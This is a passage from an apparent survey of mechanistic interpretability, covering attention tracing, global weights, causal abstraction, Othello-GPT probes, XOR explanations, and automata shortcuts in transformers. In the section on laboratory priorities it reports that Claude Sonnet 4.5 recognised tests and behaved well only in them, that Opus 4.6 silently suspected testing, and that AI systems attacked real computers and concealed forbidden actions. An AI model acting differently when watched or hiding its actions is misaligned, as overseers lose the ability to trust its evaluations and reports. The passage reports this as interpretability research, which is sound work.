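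Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired much of this in July 2025. An attention head computes its score for a position by multiplying two lists of numbers, one from the token that is looking for information and one from the token that might supply it. If features describe both tokens, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

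score = Σ qᵢ × kⱼ × mᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the activation of a feature on the searching token, kⱼ is the activation of a feature on the other token, and mᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. Constants and errors add a few more terms. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow, so they knew which heads' scores to examine.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that had copied features for "aunt" onto the first "Sally" responded to a pairing of "first name" with "title before a name". Later heads attended from the second "Aunt" to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", only in these heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. This required changing about 3 to 10 per cent of all the heads. When the researchers prevented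 the other heads from adjusting, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because some heads compensate for others that fail.

A multiple-choice question shows what the repair explains and what it leaves out. Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and it answers B. The responsible heads have a general tendency to attend to a "correct answer" feature, and this tendency is stronger when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppose the "correct answer" feature has activation 2 on option B. A constant of 1 with m = 0.5 adds 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 to B's score, and a "multiple-choice" feature of activation 3 with m = 0.5 adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, for a total of 4. Heads divide their attention in proportion to e raised to the score, so if the other two options score 0, B receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2), or about 96 per cent, of the attention.

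But if C also scored 4, B's share would drop to about half even though B's score hadn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. They also couldn't determine how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because errors hid the inputs from the question.

The method has also undermined a plausible explanation. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that colour with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads responds when "banana" and the colour fit together, and another responds when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish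 "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model works out the sum first. Someone who asked Haiku for its reasons would probably have accepted the step-by-step explanation.

To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues used features of the residual stream at each layer instead of transcoder features. As a result, influence that passes through the feed-forward layers is no longer a simple sum, so an explanation may hold only very close to the prompt in question. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes another approach for the older model GPT-2. It replaces both the attention calculations and the feed-forward layers with transcoders. For the attention scores, about 10 to 20 features are active on each token.

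### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains a single run, but part of each connection in it is the same in every run. One feature writes a pattern of numbers into the residual stream, a later feature responds to a pattern of numbers there, and how well the two patterns match depends only on the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues call these fixed connections global weights. A map of them would come close to a readable law for the stand-in model, except that it would leave out the influence that passes through attention.

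In practice the map is hard to read because of interference. Imagine a residual stream of just two numbers that carries signals from three features. The features are farthest apart when they write in directions 120 degrees from one another. A later feature that reads the first direction then has a connection of 1 to the first feature, but also −0.5 to each of the other two, because two dimensions can't hold three perpendicular directions. A real model has millions of features sharing a few thousand numbers. When the researchers listed the strongest global weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connections were to features with no obvious relation to games.

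Many connections in the global map join features that are never active together in ordinary text. A single-prompt graph avoids most of this problem because each arrow is a weight multiplied by an activation, so an inactive feature contributes zero however large its weights are.

The obvious remedy is to bring in information about which features do occur together. One of the researchers' measures is

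strength = weight × (average of source × target) / (average of target)

Suppose a target feature has activations 0, 0, 2 and 2 on four prompts. A source with activations 5, 5, 0 and 0 has a large weight of 0.9, but its strength is 0 because it is never active on the same prompts as the target. Another source, with activations 0, 0, 3 and 3, has a weight of only 0.1 but a strength of 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.3. More of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked by strength.

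However, this measure can miss suppression. If the first source had a weight of −0.9, its strength would still be 0, even though it might be the reason the target was inactive on the first two prompts. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Single-prompt graphs also miss such effects because they show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the effect in Haiku by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

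Restricting the subject to addition worked better. The researchers took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were understandable. For example, features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both fed a feature for answers ending in 5. This is a type-level explanation of how the stand-in adds, and it includes the graph for 36 and 59 as one case.

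Anthropic has since studied the problem in a much smaller model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how much they affect the output and whether they help or harm performance. They define an interference weight as a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. If researchers could identify these weights reliably, they could remove them and interpret the rest.

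Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks the whole approach rests on a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of an image network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If this also holds for language models, researchers could trace the original model directly, without a stand-in that might work differently. But in Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons, the transcoders did substantially better than the neurons of their 18-layer model, even after the researchers set weak neuron activations to zero. Interpretable neurons also wouldn't solve the attention problem.

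Better tools alone would not remove the difficulty with global weights, because a language model's governing dynamics also cover states that no text ever produces. A general account of the model's behavior requires knowing which states do occur, and the weights alone don't contain that information. For a single-prompt graph, the run provides this information.

### Learning from many runs

One way to build a general explanation is to average many graphs, and the measure of strength above is close to an average of their direct connections. However, graphs for similar prompts may not share any nodes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, since each feature for saying "during" responded only in some contexts. Larger transcoders made the features even more specific. So before anyone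 can combine graphs, they have to decide which features count as the same, and they also have to account for circuits that can differ from prompt to prompt.

A more successful strategy has been to find a mechanism in a few runs and test it on many. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions, each paired with a sentence saying that the user would do something harmful with the information. Haiku answered every question correctly without the extra sentence and only 48.1 per cent with it. Researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal in the attention heads and kept the heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. This supports a claim about the whole set of questions without a complete graph for any of them, though the update describes the work as preliminary.

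Much of the tracing work in 2026 narrows the question or extends the method to other kinds of model:

- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws graphs only of the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason, and treats everything the two share as background.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces backwards from a concept that a probe detects, instead of from the model's output.
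- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the graphs to models that take in images, and still relies on human experts to pick out the final circuit.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) traces models that generate images. Features chosen with its graphs corrected a model's habitual colour for an object more often than features that were merely active at the same time, and destroyed the object less often. In one of the models, they still destroyed it about a third of the time.

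The first two are attractive because people who ask for an explanation usually want to know about a contrast or a particular state, not everything that happened. Open software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) also lets researchers outside the large companies train transcoders and build graphs.

### From full decomposition to particular problems

The companies that developed these methods no longer prioritize decomposing models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now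 concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

One of DeepMind's examples shows that finding an internal state can be useful even when nobody has traced the path to it. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers identified a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This single intervention showed, without a graph, that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour.

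Laboratories are still interested in explaining single cases. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, people often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, which is a question about one run. At least for now, though, the laboratories have put aside the hope of answering such questions by first obtaining a readable version of the whole network.

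Some newer tools describe intermediate states without connecting them. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts represented at a middle layer. It averages the effects of small changes over many token positions and uses this general summary of many runs to interpret each new one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the lens by grouping similar activations before averaging, because some positions contribute mostly noise.

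Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and turn activations into ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and the researchers confirmed this with other methods. In Chalmers's terms, such a tool produces something like a thought log but not a reason log, so an auditor who reads that the model suspected a test still has to find out whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

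## How can a real intermediate state be told from one the analyst reads in?

Researchers often look for a network's intermediate states by training probes on its activations, but a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Suppose we add a fifth middle neuron to the small parity network that adds up its four bits. This neuron copies the first bit and connects to the final neuron with a weight of 0. A probe can read the first bit from it perfectly, yet changing its activation never changes the answer.

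Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represented it.

A powerful probe can also do the computation itself. For example, a probe could XOR the bits in the device that only stores them as a list, and report their parity.

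### A board inside a game-playing network

The best-known attempt to deal with both problems involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played, with no indication that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.02 per cent when the training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

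They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. But nonlinear probes misclassified about 26 per cent of squares on an untrained copy of the network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read.

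To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then checked the predicted moves against the edited board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the edit were scored against the same edited boards. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have memorized the right moves.

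*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why earlier linear probes had failed. They were trained to classify discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, in the same pattern as XOR, which a weighted sum can't compute. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares. The researchers could now flip a disc just by adding a multiple of a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. A linear probe has little capacity to work out the board by itself, so this is better evidence of a real intermediate state than the original probes gave. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan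 and Søgaard, 2025) later reported that seven language models trained on the game all learned the board layout.

It is less certain that the board explains every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer to get the whole board right with the first to get the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and more often so towards the end. When few squares are empty, the network may be able to find legal moves by a shortcut. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. So a state could have controlled an output even in a run where something else may have produced it, much as Suzy's rock would have broken the bottle if Billy's had missed.

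### Swapping a state between two runs

An Othello edit tests one state at a time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to test a whole algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network. They then copy the state of that part from one run into another and let the network finish. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such swap affects the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

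Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. In the base run, the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the network answers 6. In a second run, the inputs are 4, 5 and 0, so S should be 9. We copy the state of those neurons from the second run into the base run. If we are right, the network will now add 9 and 3 and answer 12.

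One swap can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues take the second run to be 4, 5, 6 in their version of this example, which also gives 12. But the answer would be 12 even if the neurons held b + c, since 1 + 11 is 12 as well. The table shows what the network would answer to 1, 2, 3 after swaps from three different runs:

| What the neurons hold | From 4, 5, 6 | From 4, 5, 0 | From 2, 7, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
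| a + b | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the last run separates all four possibilities. Researchers therefore make a large number of swaps and calculate a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the prediction / all swaps

If 940 out of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 94 per cent. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50 per cent. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to compare rival hypotheses like those in the table at each layer of a version of GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers.

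S may be spread across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ = S + 2c and h₂ = S − 2c, and the output is 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂, which equals S + c. The activations are 9 and −3 for the input 1, 2, 3, and 9 and 9 for 4, 5, 0. If we run the first input but give the first neuron its activation from the second input, nothing changes, because both activations are 9. Doing the same with only the second neuron gives an output of 9. To get 12, we have to replace the average of the two activations, which is S, and keep their difference. The activations become 15 and 3, and the output is 11.25 + 0.75 = 12.

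Taking the average and difference of two activations amounts to rotating the axes on which we plot them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method that finds such a rotation automatically by adjusting it until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. This makes the test far more useful, but the researcher is now fitting a rotation to the network, much as someone who trains a probe fits the probe.

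### When the map contains the algorithm

A rotation is a simple map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
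- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish each input from all the others.
- Every layer has at least one possible state that leads to each output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, without ever computing a + b. Its activations for 1, 2, 3 and for 4, 5, 0 are each unique to that input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify both inputs from the swapped combination. The map can then convert that combination into activations that make the network answer 12, which is 4 + 5 from the second input plus 3 from the first. The swap succeeds even though the step a + b is in the map rather than the network.

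Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can find such maps in practice. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs either both matched or both differed. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. When the maps were rotations, the score for this algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, as it would if the network had already combined the two comparisons. When the maps were reversible neural networks, the drop disappeared. These maps scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

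They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification, the task of working out, for example, that Daniel gave the snack to Justin. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger models they tested learned the task. With a nonlinear map, however, untrained models of all sizes scored 100 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task. That makes the result more damaging, since the procedure found an algorithm for choosing the right name in networks that can't choose it, so it wasn't measuring what those networks do.

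If a network stores a variable in a complicated way, a simple map such as a rotation will miss it, but a map complicated enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Even with simple maps, the criteria may not pick out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the XOR of two bits. With two middle layers of three neurons each, it was small enough for them to check all or nearly all of the possible explanations.

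They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted its activations. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each, not counting interpretations that differed only by exchanging 0 and 1.

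They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

(A OR B) AND (A NAND B)
(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

If both bits are 1, both algorithms give 0, but through different intermediate states. In the first, OR gives 1 and NAND gives 0, and the final AND combines them into 0. In the second, both bracketed expressions are 0, and so is the result. The researchers matched the intermediate values to groups of neurons and tested the matches with swaps. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Someone tracing this run could therefore give two different accounts of the intermediate steps, each with a perfect score.

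Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the middle layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

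These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. A circuit that works by itself also may not have produced the answer in the full network, where other circuits were running too. XOR is unusually easy to explain in several ways, since without noise it has only four possible inputs and there are few different swaps to make. But these points don't remove the problem of the two algorithms, and Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects it to disappear in language models has to show why.

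### Choosing between explanations

Allowing only linear maps is one way to reduce false explanations. Much current research does this, on the grounds that later layers can easily use information available as a weighted sum. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, whereas the most complicated maps scored nearly 100 per cent throughout.

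However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown that linear maps can also invent variables. Suppose that one direction in a model's activations, g, is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and that it has no effect on the verb. Another direction, n, makes the verb plural if it is above 0. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −2 for both and the model continues with "is". We now describe the same activations with two new variables:

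u = g and v = n − 3g

For the man, u is −1 and v is 1. If we keep his v but replace his u with the woman's, which is 1, then n = v + 3u becomes 4 and the verb changes to "are". The 3 that we put in the map is the only reason the swap seems to show that the model makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

Sutter and colleagues found a linear map of this kind in Pythia-1B. They also found one in Llama 3.1 8B for a more plausible variable, the 1 that people carry when they add 27 and 64. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations can't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear change to two dimensions can. To test whether the model needed those dimensions, the researchers removed them. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent,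 while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. This isn't conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, but it suggests that the model normally adds without this variable.

An analyst can also check where the network's activations lie in ordinary runs, before any swap. When the researchers looked for the real connection between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the activations for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produced plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the activations for unaltered sentences lay outside the regions where the swaps had their effect. This check helps explain a single output because it examines the network's state before anyone changed it.

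Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recommend testing explanations on new inputs. They compare the 2025 theorem to Putnam's and Searle's claims about rocks and walls. They accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because the map gives people a way to control the network, but they deny that all these implementations explain its behaviour well. If a child compares shapes and faces by making two separate comparisons, we expect the child to manage shapes and arrows too. A good explanation of a network should support similar predictions. They cite Jing Huang and others, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

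The 2025 experiments support this advice. The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when none of the names in the test sentences had been used to fit the map. Testing on a random held-out part of the data is therefore not enough. The new inputs have to differ in some way that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as people's names or the currency of a price.

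An analyst can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. In a dispute over an earlier kind of illusory feature, Zhengxuan Wu and others defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate a model. Researchers have also begun to study when different interpretations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, accepts that the map between a network and an algorithm isn't unique.

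Any explanation that reliably lets someone change a model's behaviour may be good enough if that is all they want to do. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer needs an explanation that is also true of that run. Two accounts can both be true if they group the same activations in different ways, as with the artificial neuron that was both a one-bit memory and a three-level counter. But the gender account of verbs is false of ordinary runs, however well it works for controlling the model, so accepting several explanations shouldn't mean accepting that one.

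### What a variable's name proves

Even if an explanation passes all these tests and contains a variable called "rain", the researcher chose that name. John Wentworth makes this point about systems that people usually consider easy to understand in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram's structure looks obvious to any reader, and a program could use it to reason about causes. But the program would work exactly the same way if someone replaced the names with random strings. With different names, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's sleep through bedroom temperature and exercise.

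Wentworth concludes that connecting an internal variable to something in the world is equally hard for symbolic systems and neural networks, and that programmers' labels only hide the difficulty. The XOR machine had a small version of this problem, since its rule stayed true when "odd" and "even" were swapped. A reader of the essay replied that its title goes too far, because five unlabelled variables are much easier to work out than 5,000. This is a fair correction about the amount of work, but even five variables still have to be connected to things in the world.

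Millière and Buckner adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, as do Geiger and colleagues. A state represents rain if it carries information about rain, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the state can be wrong. A probe can test the first criterion, and a swap or an edit can test the second. To test the third, a researcher could look for dry days on which the "rain" variable is high and check whether the program then predicts a slippery pavement. If the variable is also high whenever someone washes a car nearby, "water on the ground" may be a better name for it.

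## When does a computation have to pass through intermediate steps?

An analyst testing for an intermediate state first has to guess which state to look for, and the natural guess comes from the usual procedure for the task. For parity, that guess is the XOR machine's running parity, but neither the kitchen scale nor the small four-bit network ever holds a running parity. The XOR machine is a simple finite automaton. Must a network that reproduces an automaton's outputs also go through the automaton's states?

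### Combining steps in pairs

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton without computing its states one after another. The obvious way to process 1,000 symbols is to use 1,000 layers, each of which computes one new state. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth, the number of layers, grows more slowly than the length of the input. Memorising the answer to every possible input would also count, but it would take an impractically wide network, so they look for shortcuts of moderate width.

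Their general method keeps track of what the symbols do, whatever state the machine is in. In the XOR machine, a 1 flips the state and a 0 keeps it. Neighbouring symbols can be combined into one effect, and then neighbouring effects can be combined in the same way. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, this gives:

| | Bits 1–2 | Bits 3–4 | Bits 5–6 | Bits 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
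| Layer 1 | flip | keep | flip | keep |
| Layer 2 | flip (bits 1–4) | | flip (bits 5–8) | |
| Layer 3 | keep (bits 1–8) | | | |

The machine starts at 0 and the whole string leaves the state unchanged, so the parity is even. Each layer doubles the length of the stretches it covers, so 8 symbols take 3 layers, 1,000 take 10 and a million take 20.

This run's intermediate states differ from the XOR machine's, which are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Starting the XOR machine at 1 would change all eight of its states but none of the seven entries in the table. The explanation "The answer was 'even' because each half of the string flips the state, and two flips cancel" is a correct trace of the run in pairs, but it is false as an account of the XOR machine.

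For other automata, the effect of a stretch of input is harder to name. Suppose a lamp has an "on" button, an "off" button and a "reverse" button. Pressing "off" and then "reverse" leaves the lamp on, whatever it was before. In general, the effect is a list giving the state the machine would end up in from each possible starting state. The network can combine these lists in any grouping, provided it keeps them in order.

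### Counting instead of stepping

For many automata, even a fixed number of layers is enough. A transformer can compute parity in one layer by using attention to add up the bits and a feed-forward layer to decide whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues extend this using a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which breaks automata down into simpler ones, much as whole numbers break down into primes. If the pieces are only counters that wrap around and memories that can be reset, a transformer can imitate the automaton, and the depth it needs depends on the number of states, not on the length of the input.

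Another of their examples is someone walking along a corridor of five squares, who stays put when a move would run into a wall. From square 3, the moves right, right, right, left lead to squares 4, 5, 5 and 4. Adding all the moves to the starting position gives 5, which is wrong. The network can get the right answer by finding the last time the walker was at a wall and adding up only the moves since then, which doesn't require going through the positions in order. When Liu and colleagues looked inside a network trained on such corridors, they found that some attention heads picked out the moments when the walker was at a wall.

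They trained transformers with up to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata on sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 training attempts was over 99 per cent accurate for every automaton. They don't claim that the networks used the same constructions as their proofs, but the errors on the parity task are evidence of the method the networks used. About half the training symbols in that task were 1s. Accuracy fell when the test strings had a different proportion, and the networks did badly on totals that had been rare in training. A machine that stores only the running parity should be as accurate on a string with eighty 1s as on one with fifty, but a network that first computes the total may fail on totals that were rare in training. The errors are a side effect of the method, like the timing of Cummins's multipliers. Recurrent networks trained on the same task made no such errors.

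### Signs of two procedures

Li, Guo and Andreas looked more directly at how language models keep track of reshuffled objects. They wanted to know whether a model computes each state from the one before. They trained the models on sequences of 100 reshufflings of three or five objects to give the order after every reshuffling, so the outputs include all the automaton's states.

They compared four candidate procedures: going step by step, computing everything within a fixed number of layers, combining reshufflings in pairs, and a mixture that works out parity first. To tell the procedures apart, they changed the first reshuffling, which changed the final order. They then restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and checked whether the original answer came back.

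With eight reshufflings, a model that works step by step carries the effect of the first one forward by one position per layer, so restoring that effect would take the first 1, 2, 3 and then 4 positions at successive layers. A model that combines the reshufflings in pairs would need the first 1, 2, 4 and then 8 positions. The trained models showed this doubling pattern.

Some models also showed signs of the mixed procedure, in which early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (its parity), ruling out half the possible orders, and later layers select from the rest. Restoring part of the sequence in the middle layers of these models gave answers with the wrong parity. Probes could recover the parity from an early layer, and some attention heads attended mainly to odd reshufflings. On sequences longer than those used in training, these models still got the parity right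 at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong. In the other models, parity and order predictions began to fail at the same length.

In the parity-first models trained on three objects, the activations for the six possible orders formed a triangular prism. One direction encoded the parity, and the corner of the triangle encoded which of the three orders with that parity it was. A trace of a run could therefore contain "the final order is odd" well before it contained any specific order.

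Li, Guo and Andreas point out that these signs are necessary for each procedure but don't prove that a model uses exactly that procedure. A model can also finish training having learned only the parity, which is whether the order of the objects is odd or even. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) evaluated transformers with 4, 8 and 12 layers at the end of training on five objects. In 89 of 108 evaluations, the results were consistent with a network that tracked only parity, which narrows the 120 possible orders to 60.

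### A limit on fixed depth

Combining in pairs still needs more layers for longer inputs, but a trained language model has a fixed number of layers. That number is enough for short inputs, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) calculates how long an input a given depth can handle. On longer inputs, a model that answers at once needs one of the constant-depth shortcuts, and some automata probably have none.

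The standard example is finding the final order of five objects after a long series of reshufflings. With three objects, a network can find the order by counting swaps and rotations, but five objects can be reshuffled in ways that don't break down into counters and memories. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, so a fixed-depth network that could solve it could also solve every other problem in the class.

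The argument uses two classes of problems, each defined by the circuits that can solve them. NC¹ contains the problems solvable by circuits in which each gate has at most two inputs and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can take any number of inputs and output the majority value. In both cases, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input length. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions about the precision of their arithmetic, fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. If some NC¹ problems are outside TC⁰, no such transformer can handle five objects for inputs of every length.

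The limit on transformers still depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, which most researchers believe but has not been proved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong limits on TC⁰ as a central open problem, and in November 2026 *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) still said the limit on transformers holds "unless" the two classes are equal. The question may be settled soon. That same month, Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of another long-sought separation, VP ≠ VNP, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

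The limit also assumes that the width grows only polynomially and that each number in the network has only about as many digits as it takes to write down the length of the input. With fewer digits, the limits are tighter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of digits is fixed, a transformer that answers at once can't compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings. Their proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

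All of this is consistent with the accurate networks that Liu and colleagues trained on five objects. Their sequences had 100 symbols, which can be combined in pairs in only seven rounds.

### Writing the steps down

A language model can get around the limit by writing intermediate tokens before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of n symbols:

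| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Possibly slightly more |
| About n | Any finite automaton, and some harder problems |
| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In their construction for automata, a model given 1, 0, 1, 1 first writes the XOR machine's starting state, 0. At each further step, attention finds the next input bit, and a feed-forward layer applies the XOR rule to this bit and the last state written. The model therefore writes 1, 1, 0, 1 and then gives its answer. Here the network does go through the automaton's own states, in order, and anyone can read them.

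Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, with the model writing one token for each gate. A value computed in the last layer would normally have no layers left to use it. Once the model writes the value down, it re-enters at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers to process it.

They also tested the idea on shallow transformers. Without written steps, accuracy on five objects was usually about 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five positions, but networks that wrote their steps solved the task. A third group was trained on the correct partial results but couldn't feed them back in when answering, and it did much worse on the hard tasks than the networks that wrote their steps. This is good evidence that the benefit came from reusing the intermediate states, not only from the extra information in training.

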